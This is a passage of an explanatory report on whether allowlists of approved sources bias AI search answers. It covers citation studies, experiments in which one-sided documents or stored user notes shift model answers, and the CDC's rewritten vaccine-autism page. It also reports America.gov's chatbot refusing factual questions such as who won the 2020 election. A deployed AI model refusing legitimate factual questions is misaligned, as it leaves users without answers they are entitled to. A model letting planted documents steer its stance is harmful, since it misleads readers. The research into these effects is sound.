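Researchers can also look for a real difference in accuracy by examining individual claims instead of outlets' reputations. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) did this in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, using Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with one another approve of it, which makes it hard for one party's supporters to get a note accepted on their own.

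Between January 2023 and June 2024, 19,569 notes on posts by Republicans or Democrats reached that standard, about 70% of them on Republicans' posts. A random sample found more posts by Democrats, so the difference isn't explained by Republicans posting more. Volunteers proposed more notes on Republicans' posts, which could reflect the volunteers' own politics, but those notes were also more likely to win approval from both sides (10.4%, against 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts).

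The study doesn't depend on journalists' opinions of any site, so it strengthens the case that the gap is partly real. But volunteers choose which posts to check, and a politician's careless post is different from a newspaper article. An outlet could be accurate even if many of its readers post falsehoods.

Together with the ratings by Republican panels, this makes it likely that real differences in accuracy account for a good part of the gap. It is still unclear whether NewsGuard treats right-leaning outlets near the cutoff the same way as left-leaning ones. A more direct test would be to have a politically balanced team fact-check random articles from outlets on both sides, with the names removed. If right-leaning outlets had lower NewsGuard scores than left-leaning ones with the same error rate, the ratings would be biased.

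NewsGuard could answer part of the question without new research by publishing how often left-leaning and right-leaning sites pass each of its nine criteria. If most of the gap came from the criterion on false content, critics would have to dispute particular fact-checks. If most of it came from the criteria on corrections, disclosure and labelling opinion, a chatbot that used the cutoff to avoid falsehoods would be excluding some right-leaning sites for other reasons.

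## Whether restriction narrows the range of views

If a list excludes more right-leaning sites than left-leaning ones, the AI's answers draw on fewer right-leaning outlets. Readers may still see the right's arguments, because the number of outlets a system uses, their political range and the positions its answers report can vary separately.

A long list of outlets doesn't guarantee a full range of positions. Nearly all the papers on a list of 200 European business papers might discuss whether Iceland should join the EU in terms of trade and interest rates and hardly mention fishing rights. One long article in an Icelandic newspaper that interviewed both campaigns could supply the main arguments on each side. Political spread doesn't guarantee a full range either, since a list split evenly between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning American papers could miss a view that neither party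 holds.

Critics of allowlists worry most about the positions, but researchers have mostly measured the outlets, which are easier to count.

### Counting outlets by how much a system uses them

Counting outlets can mislead, because a system might cite one outlet a thousand times and a hundred others once each. A better measure of citation concentration is 1 divided by the sum of each outlet's squared share of the citations.

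Suppose a chatbot takes half its citations from one outlet and a tenth from each of five others. Squaring each outlet's share and adding the squares gives 0.25 + (5 × 0.01) = 0.30, and 1 divided by 0.30 is about 3.3. The chatbot cited six outlets, but its citations are as concentrated as if about 3.3 outlets had shared them equally.

Many studies use the Gini index instead, which is 0 when every cited outlet gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them. But if the chatbot also cited a hundred small papers once each, its Gini index would rise even though its readers would have more outlets to look at.

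Both measures also treat outlets as independent. If the five smaller outlets in the example all reprinted the same news agency report, the reader would get two accounts of the story.

### What AI systems cite without a list

Whether a list narrows the range of views depends on how wide that range is in open search. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 65,000 responses from 12 AI search models. The responses date from March to May 2025 and come from a website where people compare two systems' answers to their own questions. About 9% of the 366,000 citations went to news outlets, and the table covers only those. Its third column applies the formula above to the shares Yang published for each company's 20 most-cited outlets. For Google and Perplexity the result is only a minimum, because most of their news citations went to outlets outside the top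 20.

| Company | News outlets cited | Equivalent number of equal outlets | Share of top 20 | Gini index | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | About 12 | 67.3% | 0.83 | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | 881 | More than 75 | 31.9% | 0.69 | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | More than 85 | 28.5% | 0.77 | 23.6% | 1.2% |

OpenAI's models could search the whole web, yet Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. An allowlist of 30 outlets, all cited equally, would have given readers more variety. The Gini index can be misleading here. It makes Perplexity's citations look more unequal than Google's, mainly because Perplexity cited so many outlets only once or twice.

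Yang describes the citations as having a pronounced liberal bias. Most went to centrist outlets, but Perplexity cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and OpenAI nearly 50 times as often. The gap remained after Yang adjusted for the subject and wording of the questions.

However, the label "left-leaning" depends on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter. By this measure, Le Monde, El País, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC all lean left, probably because Americans who share foreign news tend to be Democrats. Most of the questions also weren't political. The figures are good evidence that these systems rarely cited right-leaning outlets, but weaker evidence of how far their answers on American politics leaned left.

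Using traditional search instead doesn't obviously avoid this. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. On average, the sites returned by each of the eight leaned left, according to ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose own neutrality is disputed.

Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems spread their citations a little more evenly across domains than Google and Bing did. Of all the domains, 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary search, and 37% appeared only in AI answers. This is compatible with Yang's result, because Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website and compared AI with ordinary search, while Yang looked only at news outlets.

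But no reader sees all 55,936 answers, so a system can use a wide variety of sites overall and still show each person very few. The average AI answer cited 3.4 domains, compared with 7.3 on the first page of search results. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited nothing in 38%. The number of sources also depends on the task. GPT-5 cited about 20 pages per conversation when Vykopal and colleagues asked it about claims that fact-checkers had covered.

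A cited page may also contribute little to the answer. In March 2026 *Answer Bubbles* reported that three AI search systems gave too much weight to Wikipedia and long pages, and too little to government sites and short pages. Adding a short official notice to a list might put another link under the answer without changing the text much.

Companies may feel little pressure from users to widen the range of views. Yang examined 1,534 cases in which someone preferred one of two answers that both cited news. People tended to choose the longer answer, but neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a detectable effect on their choice.

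### Licences and blocked crawlers

Even an open search doesn't reach everything, because publishers decide whether AI companies may copy their work, and some companies pay for permission. By spring 2025, OpenAI's partners included the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios, Time, The Atlantic, Le Monde and Prisa, which owns the Spanish newspaper El País and the sports paper AS. Together, these eight outlets received 37% of OpenAI's news citations in Yang's data. Only the Associated Press was also among the 20 outlets that Google's or Perplexity's models cited most.

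Licensing seems the most likely reason that a Spanish sports paper was OpenAI's seventh most-cited news source, though Yang didn't study licences and the people who used OpenAI's models may have asked different questions. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, came fifth for Perplexity but was missing from OpenAI's top 20. The lawsuit may not be the reason, because the paper was also missing from Google's top 20.

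The BBC, which has threatened to sue AI companies that copy its site without permission, is a clearer case. Three of the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested almost never cited it, but Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers, and the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, according to Stanford HAI. The researchers think these differences almost certainly have as much to do with crawling and licensing rules as with how well each chatbot searches. They know of no public partnership between Grok and the BBC, and suggest that Grok may crawl more aggressively.

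Two operators could therefore adopt the same allowlist and end up with different sources. Approving the BBC would add a major source to one chatbot and almost nothing to another. A list with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning papers could also become lopsided in practice if more papers on one side blocked the crawler.

### Truth Search AI

In August 2025 Trump Media & Technology Group, President Trump's social media company, added an AI search tool called Truth Search AI to its network, Truth Social. The tool runs on Perplexity's technology, so reporters could ask it and Perplexity's own product the same questions and see how a different choice of outlets affected the answers.

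Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compares Truth Social's AI search with Perplexity's public site on seven questions, including what happened on January 6, 2021, and whether Trump lost the 2020 election. Fox News was the most common or the only listed source in all seven of Truth Social's answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's public site cited none of these, and instead used Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. Yet the answers were "generally similar" in most cases.

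The Washington Post also found that the tool contradicted Trump despite its conservative sources. *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reported that the tool called tariffs a tax on Americans and rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. When the Post asked who the best president was, the tool cited a Fox News article and said Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents. It added that conservative commentators often named Trump.

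Later tests had similar results. Android Authority's *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025) asked both tools about the successes and failures of the previous administration's economic policies. Perplexity Pro cited up to 20 sources and Truth Search AI far fewer, but both listed successes and failures, and the reviewer noticed no significant bias. The Independent's *Trump's own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims* describes a five-question test of Truth Search AI that The Bulwark ran a few months after the launch. Its answers still contradicted the president's claims about tariffs and the election.

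These tests suggest that a one-sided set of outlets need not produce one-sided answers. The model may have relied on what it had learned in training, or the conservative outlets may have reported the same basic facts, as Fox News did with the polls about Obama. Most of the questions had well-documented answers, so the sources might matter more for a disputed question, such as whether tariffs are a good idea.

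All of this evidence is informal and comes from reporters who asked a handful of questions. It isn't certain that Truth Social used an allowlist. Perplexity's spokesman first told the Post that Truth Social had limited the sources, then said only that it probably had, because Perplexity can't see how its customers set up their tools. Perplexity's own products may also have used a different model from the one on Truth Social.

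### Changing the documents

Controlled experiments have found much larger effects, mostly on matters of opinion. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 debates from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against contested proposals. They asked models to choose a side, first without giving them any arguments and then with arguments that were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced.

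Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Its answers always favoured removal when it was given only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97.2% of the time when it was given only arguments against. A single dissenting document could have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B's answers about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, were always negative when it was given only criticism of the law. After the researchers added one favourable argument, only 6.7% were negative.

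That is an extreme example, and the models didn't follow their documents on every issue. In 39% of the combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95% of the time when given no arguments. Every model tested on all 107 debates had some issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its position. This fits the Truth Search AI results, where a model may have had firm answers before it read anything.

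Documents could also lead a model to give an opinion where it would otherwise decline. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when given no arguments, but these refusals disappeared when it was given arguments to read, even balanced ones.

However, the models had to pick one of two positions, whereas a chatbot answering an ordinary question can describe both. The experiment shows that documents can change which side a model favours, but it does not show whether the model's answer would leave out the other side.

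Accurate documents, like false ones, can shift an answer. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added true but one-sided documents to a collection on 210 controversial questions. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a topic, the answers of all four models moved towards the side those documents supported.

The researchers then gave the models five documents per question (two in favour, two against and one neutral) and told them to avoid bias. This brought the average stance back close to the middle, so five documents can be enough if someone balances them. Balancing works only if the collection has documents on both sides, and a list drawn from one political camp may lack them.

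Answers scored +1 if they favoured a proposal, −1 if they opposed it and 0 if they were neutral. A system that argued strongly for half the proposals and strongly against the other half would therefore average 0, just like one that gave both sides every time. The result shows that the models stopped leaning one way overall, but a reader could still have received a one-sided answer.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, came closer to measuring what readers see. They wrote 1,907 questions about American news and gave models three articles for each, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They broke the answers into separate facts and looked for those that only one side had reported and that might sway a reader. These facts can be true. For example, an article about a special election in North Carolina might dwell on a ballot scandal from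 the previous year, or on Trump's rally the night before.

The models typically repeated between half and two-thirds of these slanted facts from each side. The paper describes this as selective amplification of some sides, but in the main test the differences between sides were small enough to be due to chance for every model. Balanced sources therefore led to answers that included some of each side's slant, rather than neutral answers. That may be good for a reader who wants to know what the different camps emphasise.

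The answers also left out much of what the three sides reported, even though the models had been given all three. GPT-4o mini, which had the best coverage, included only 59% of the facts that were shared or had no slant. Instructions to be balanced mostly produced shorter answers with fewer facts of every kind. The models were small or old by current standards, and people agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

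### Changing the name on the page

A model may also give a page more weight because of who published it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences, which were similar across models from different companies.

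The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, the model had to choose between three articles, one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the text alone, the choices shifted noticeably. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried the name of one of those outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source barely reduced this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

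So an operator could put Fox News and the New York Times on the same list and still get answers that mostly follow one of them. But preferring certain publishers is sometimes sensible. In the same study, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers and only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. The test also made models choose one article, so it may exaggerate how much the publisher's name matters when a model can use all three.

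In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented newspapers, government agencies and people so that the reputations of real outlets would not affect the results, and had them disagree about facts such as a building's budget. Eleven of the 13 models preferred claims from both government agencies and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media users. But repeating the less trusted source's claim could reverse that preference. A list that bars social media would keep out claims repeated there, but approved newspapers also repeat one another. If a model treats six copies of a news agency report as six confirmations, it may favour that report over a local reporter's different finding.

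Stored information about a user can also affect which sources a system cites. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the US midterm elections using the same search results but different stored notes about the user. A note that the user liked a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted the citations politically to the right.

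The note about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points. An allowlist could prevent that by removing those sources from the results. But two people with different notes could still get different selections of the approved outlets, and neither would know what the other had seen.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have compared the views that AI answers report with and without an allowlist. The Icelandic researchers measured the political lean of the cited outlets' audiences and the quality of the answers, but not which arguments the answers included. The reporters who tried Truth Search AI compared what the answers said, but only informally and on a few questions.

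Hagar's software, TRACE, would make a proper experiment fairly easy. It can give a model a search tool that returns results the researcher has chosen in advance, so the model, the instructions and the number of pages can all stay the same. For each question, the researcher would prepare four sets of results:

- pages from an open search
- pages from a long list, such as NewsGuard AI's 12,000 publishers
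- pages from a short list of well-known outlets
- pages from an equally short list that someone had balanced politically

Comparing the two short lists would show the effect of political spread, and comparing the first two sets would show what a long list leaves out.

The questions should include matters of opinion, such as whether Iceland should join the EU, and disputes with a documented answer, such as who won the 2020 election. Before anyone ran a search, people from each side would write down the arguments they expected a fair answer to mention. Icelandic opponents of membership might list control of fishing grounds, and supporters a stable currency. Judges from different political backgrounds would then read the answers without the links. They would mark which arguments appeared, how much space each received, and whether each argument's supporters would accept the way it was described.

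In half the runs, the researcher would remove the outlets' names from the pages to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the publisher's reputation. Each question would need several runs, because the same model can mention an argument in one run and omit it in the next. The researcher would also count refusals separately, as in the medical test proposed earlier.

The judges would also need to separate arguments from false claims. If a list removes the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, the answer reports one fewer position, but most people wouldn't count that as a loss. If it removes the case for keeping control of Icelandic fishing grounds, readers lose an argument they might have found persuasive.

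## What happens when an official source changes or is wrong

A list of trusted sites may stop working well because the organisations on it can rewrite their pages, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did in November 2025 with its page on vaccines and autism. Almost anyone drawing up a list of trusted medical sites would have included the CDC, and it is one of the five domains in OpenAI's semaglutide example.

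### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In a copy saved in August 2025, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* begins by telling parents that studies have shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder". It adds that no vaccine ingredient has been linked to autism.

The CDC changed its text on vaccines and autism on November 19, 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. The agency now calls its old statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out infant vaccines as a possible cause. It also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link.

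The CDC's web page on vaccines and autism still has its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but with an asterisk. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* reports that, according to a footnote, the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Senator Bill Cassidy, is a doctor who cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary.

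The CDC says it made the change to comply with the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish. Koda reported for CNN that Kennedy, a longtime anti-vaccine activist, had directed the change. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the CDC's chief medical officer that August, said the agency's scientists were not involved.

The evidence does not support the new wording. According to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, independent researchers in seven countries have conducted 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism since 1998, involving 5.6 million people. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said the studies reached the "clear and unambiguous" conclusion that there is no link.

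The CDC is right on the narrower point that reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But a lack of studies on one vaccine isn't a reason to suspect it, and research can rarely rule out a possibility completely. Researchers have studied the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) far more. The CDC acknowledges that reviews found no association for MMR, "with a high strength of evidence", but discounts the studies because they are observational.

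The CDC also treats its evidence selectively. The old version cited a 2013 study of all the vaccines given in a child's first two years, which found that children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances that prompt an immune response. The new version leaves that study out. It cites a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, but highlights a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome reported in its supplementary tables. Pharmacy Times' *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* notes that the study found no such association overall among 1.2 million children. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find a few differences by chance.

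Other medical organisations objected at once. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, directed readers to systematic reviews that found no association between vaccines and autism. A Texas pediatrician wondered whether someone had hacked the CDC's site, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link*. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded, celebrated the change as "the biggest health reversal of our lifetime".

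Official wording matters here because many people are unsure what to believe. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* reports that 63% of American adults had come across the false claim that researchers have proved MMR vaccines cause autism. Fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true, and most chose "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccinations, though the poll can't show that their beliefs caused this.

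### Why a list accepts the new text

An allowlist is a list of approved web addresses, and the CDC changed the page's text without changing its address. A filter that allowed the page on November 18 would still have allowed it on November 20, even if the list had included only the vaccine-safety section or that one page. A search index might have kept the old text until its software next visited the page.

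When a regulator withdraws a drug or finds a new side effect, an operator usually wants its chatbot to use the new page immediately, without waiting for someone to approve it. This automatic trust becomes a problem when an agency replaces a sound page with a misleading one.

A restricted search can also make the mistake harder to notice. On the open web, the CDC's page appears alongside pages from the pediatricians' academy and news reports about the change. Four of the five domains in OpenAI's sample list (the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration, PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov) belong to agencies in Kennedy's department, and the fifth is the World Health Organization's. PubMed makes this less dangerous because it mostly holds abstracts by independent researchers, including many of the studies that found no link. But a model searching for a plain answer for parents might well use the CDC's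 page instead of a set of abstracts.

The model may not detect the problem either. The new page has numbered references and quotes respected reviews, so it looks much more rigorous than an ordinary anti-vaccine site. Pradhan and Goley found that models gave too much weight to a source whose statistics looked rigorous but were impossible. Schuster and colleagues found that most models favoured claims from government agencies over claims from individuals.

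### A chatbot that uses only official sources

America.gov relies on official sources even more heavily than any list of medical sites does. The White House launched it on September 29, 2026, as a single place to ask about federal services. The General Services Administration runs the site, which uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and describes itself as politically neutral (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

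The day after the launch, CBS News published a test by its medical correspondent, Céline Gounder, who had asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reported that some answers were right and others wrong. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. That promise is less reassuring to a parent worried about autism now that the page has changed.

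On other subjects, official sources led the chatbot to contradict the government that built it. When asked about fraud in the 2020 election, it said federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It also rejected President Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

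*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) gives more examples. Trump had said that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden, but the chatbot found only 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under the relevant chapter of the law. Trump had also claimed that the country was requiring 72 "jabs" for children, and the chatbot used CDC material to explain that the agency issues guidance and does not require 72 shots.

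These answers are good evidence that using a list of government sites doesn't automatically make a model repeat the government's current political message. Different agencies compiled the records over many years, often under other presidents, and rewriting all of them would take far more work than rewriting one page. But the models probably also knew from training who won in 2020, so the records may not fully explain the answers. On vaccines and autism, by contrast, an official had already rewritten the page that most directly addresses the question.

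### Control over sources and control over topics

Within hours of the launch, the chatbot began refusing some of these questions. The table combines reports by Legum, The Straits Times and Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*.

| When | Subject of the question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 29, morning | Whether grocery prices had fallen sharply | No, with official price data |
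| Tuesday afternoon | The same | Refused |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered again |
| Wednesday morning | Who won the 2020 election | Refused for some users, while others were told Biden |
| Wednesday | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused |
| Wednesday | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, with official price data |
| Wednesday, when Axios published | Who won the 2020 election | Biden |

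Nobody established the cause, though Legum describes the chatbot as "censored". David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that the model might treat such questions as borderline too political, so it could answer or refuse by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle them differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, which could explain why some users kept getting one response after others began to get a different one. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails might also be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

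Chance explains Wednesday's answers fairly well, since people in different places got different answers to the same question. It less obviously explains Tuesday's refusals, which began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. A change to the instructions could explain both the refusals and their later disappearance. A few screenshots can't show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same questions hundreds of times before and after the refusals began. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site.

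A lack of sources did not cause the refusals. The chatbot told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results", even though federal records of the results were still available and some colleagues were getting answers from them.

An operator can therefore control a chatbot's answers by changing the documents, as the CDC did, or by telling the model not to discuss a subject. Outsiders can more easily detect a changed document. Reporters compared the CDC's old and new wording within a day, but they couldn't see America.gov's instructions, and the chatbot declined to share them. An auditor who approved all 29,000 sources would still not know which questions the chatbot had been told to avoid. The operator should publish its rules on topics as well as its list of sources.

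A government can also offer a chatbot without restricting its sources. According to Government Executive (2026), a federal nutrition site used the public version of Grok. IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* reports that the chatbot said the official dietary guidelines' emphasis on saturated fats and animal proteins "contradicts longstanding evidence". A chatbot confined to the current guidelines would have had less basis for that criticism. But the same article reports that the chatbot also gave embarrassing advice about which foods to insert in one's rectum, so wider access to sources did not make it reliable.

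### How ChatGPT answered after the change

Kennedy has argued that AI will free patients from having to trust experts. On the day America.gov launched, he said it would let Americans "fact check their own medical advice". *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) quotes the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel's reply that AI gathers information from the medical literature, so what people get from it "is medical expertise". If Emanuel is right, one revised page should not easily sway a general chatbot, because its training included decades of research that contradicts the revision.

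An informal test in October 2026 supports him. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics asked ChatGPT questions that a hesitant parent might ask about measles vaccination. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine and said the best available evidence shows that the vaccine does not cause autism. When the testers asked for help justifying a refusal to their doctor, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history instead.

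ChatGPT also cited the CDC for the recommended ages and said that two doses were 97% effective. The agency can be misleading on autism and still be a useful source on the measles vaccination schedule.

But this was an easy case, because even on its revised page the CDC acknowledges that the evidence on the MMR vaccine is strong. A question about the vaccines that babies receive in their first six months would be a harder test, because the new wording is mainly aimed at those. One informal test of one chatbot also can't show how others would answer, or how ChatGPT would answer if it could read only government sites.

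Other studies don't show whether AI answers changed when the page did. In July 2025, before the page changed, Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* described a clear answer from GPT-4 that no credible evidence linked vaccines to autism. The BMJ Open audit also predates the change. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini a 28-item questionnaire on autism and found that they endorsed myths more often than 178 people in Spain did. This is a reason not to assume that models are safe from misinformation about autism, but the study didn't compare answers before and after a source changed.

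Copies of both versions of the page exist, so researchers could measure its effect by asking a model the same questions with the old text, the new text and no text, then repeating the test with open search. In the MillStone experiment, one-sided documents reversed some of the models' positions and left others unchanged. Models may keep their position on vaccines and autism, but it would be better to test this before a government chatbot answers millions of parents.

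### Adding independent authorities

The simplest protection against one bad page is to require more than one source. If the CDC disagreed with the World Health Organization and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the software could send the answer for review or tell the reader about the dispute.

This works only if the authorities are independent of one another, which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration are not. An operator should check who funds each organisation and who can overrule its scientists, rather than just count domains. Even independent authorities can make the same mistake, as health bodies probably did when they dismissed the lab-leak theory too confidently. A majority rule would have made that mistake last longer.

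Professional bodies and foreign health agencies are useful because an American health secretary can't edit their pages, but they have their own interests and blind spots. Foreign agencies can help answer whether a vaccine causes autism, but which vaccines a child is due depends on the country. Kennedy's department has also changed the American childhood schedule, which Cassidy criticised as having "no scientific input on safety risks", according to Axios. A parent who asks what the government now recommends needs the new schedule, even if most pediatricians disagree with it.

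American doctors have already had to work out whom to trust instead of the CDC. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) quotes John Snyder, a Massachusetts pediatrician who had relied on the agency for 30 years and now calls it "a completely unreputable source of information". Many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC's website, and some are writing their own guidance.

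These doctors noticed that a trusted source had changed and looked for alternatives, which an allowlist can't do by itself. Their solution would be difficult for a chatbot to copy, because it can't use a clinic's new handout until someone puts it online and approves the site. Families in different places may also get different advice. Snyder had also used the CDC for outbreak reports and travel recommendations. An operator that removed the whole CDC domain because of the autism page would lose that information too, and some of it may have no good substitute.

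### Watching for changes and keeping old copies

Software can save a copy of each approved page and alert someone when the text changes. This would have caught the November rewrite, and it can catch changes that a reader would probably miss. In April 2026 the CDC still explained in a footnote that it had kept the old heading because of the agreement with the Senate committee's chair. By September it had replaced that footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. The rest of the text was essentially the same, but readers could no longer see why the page had a heading that contradicted it.

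An operator that tracks changes to official pages may receive more alerts than it can review. If each of America's 29,000 .gov sites changed one page a week, it would receive more than 4,000 alerts a day, mostly about new dates, broken links and other trivial edits. The operator could watch only the most important pages, such as those on vaccines, drug doses and emergencies, and use a model to filter out trivial changes. A person with medical knowledge would still need to judge the rest. Alerts also don't reveal errors that were already on a page when the operator first approved it.

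Reviewers need to know whether an agency has found new evidence or only changed its position. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the updated CDC page cited no new research. That should have been reason enough to hold back the new text until an expert had read it. But a rule that blocked every surprising change would be a mistake, because real discoveries are often surprising.

While the review is under way, a chatbot could answer from the last approved copy. Dated copies also settle arguments about what an agency published and when. History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* added a note dating the CDC's change to "Wednesday, November 18", but that Wednesday was the 19th.

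Old copies soon become dangerous too, as the outdated articles in the Icelandic archive showed. A saved page on a drug could omit a warning issued last week. The operator might use saved copies only for conclusions that rest on many years of research, and always fetch the latest version for recalls, doses and outbreaks. It should also tell readers when an answer comes from an older copy, because it is overruling the agency by using one.

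### Telling readers that authorities disagree

A parent can find the CDC's new position with one search, so a chatbot that never mentioned it might look dishonest or out of date.

The opposite mistake would be to report only that the CDC says one thing and pediatricians say another. Some chatbots treated Kremlin propaganda similarly, describing it as one side of "conflicting reports". Many people in KFF's poll were already unsure about vaccines and autism, and an answer that gave both positions equal weight would probably leave them unsure.

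A better answer would consist of statements that a reader could check. It would begin with the fact that large studies in several countries have found no link between vaccines and autism. It would then explain that the CDC changed its wording in November 2025, that the change relies on studies not having ruled out a link, and that the American Academy of Pediatrics rejects the new wording.

That answer requires the operator, or its model, to judge which authority has the better evidence. This is fairly easy for vaccines and autism. When studies are few and respected bodies disagree for good reasons, the chatbot should give the competing recommendations and say the matter is unsettled. Someone still has to decide which kind of question it is, because a list of approved domains doesn't include that information.
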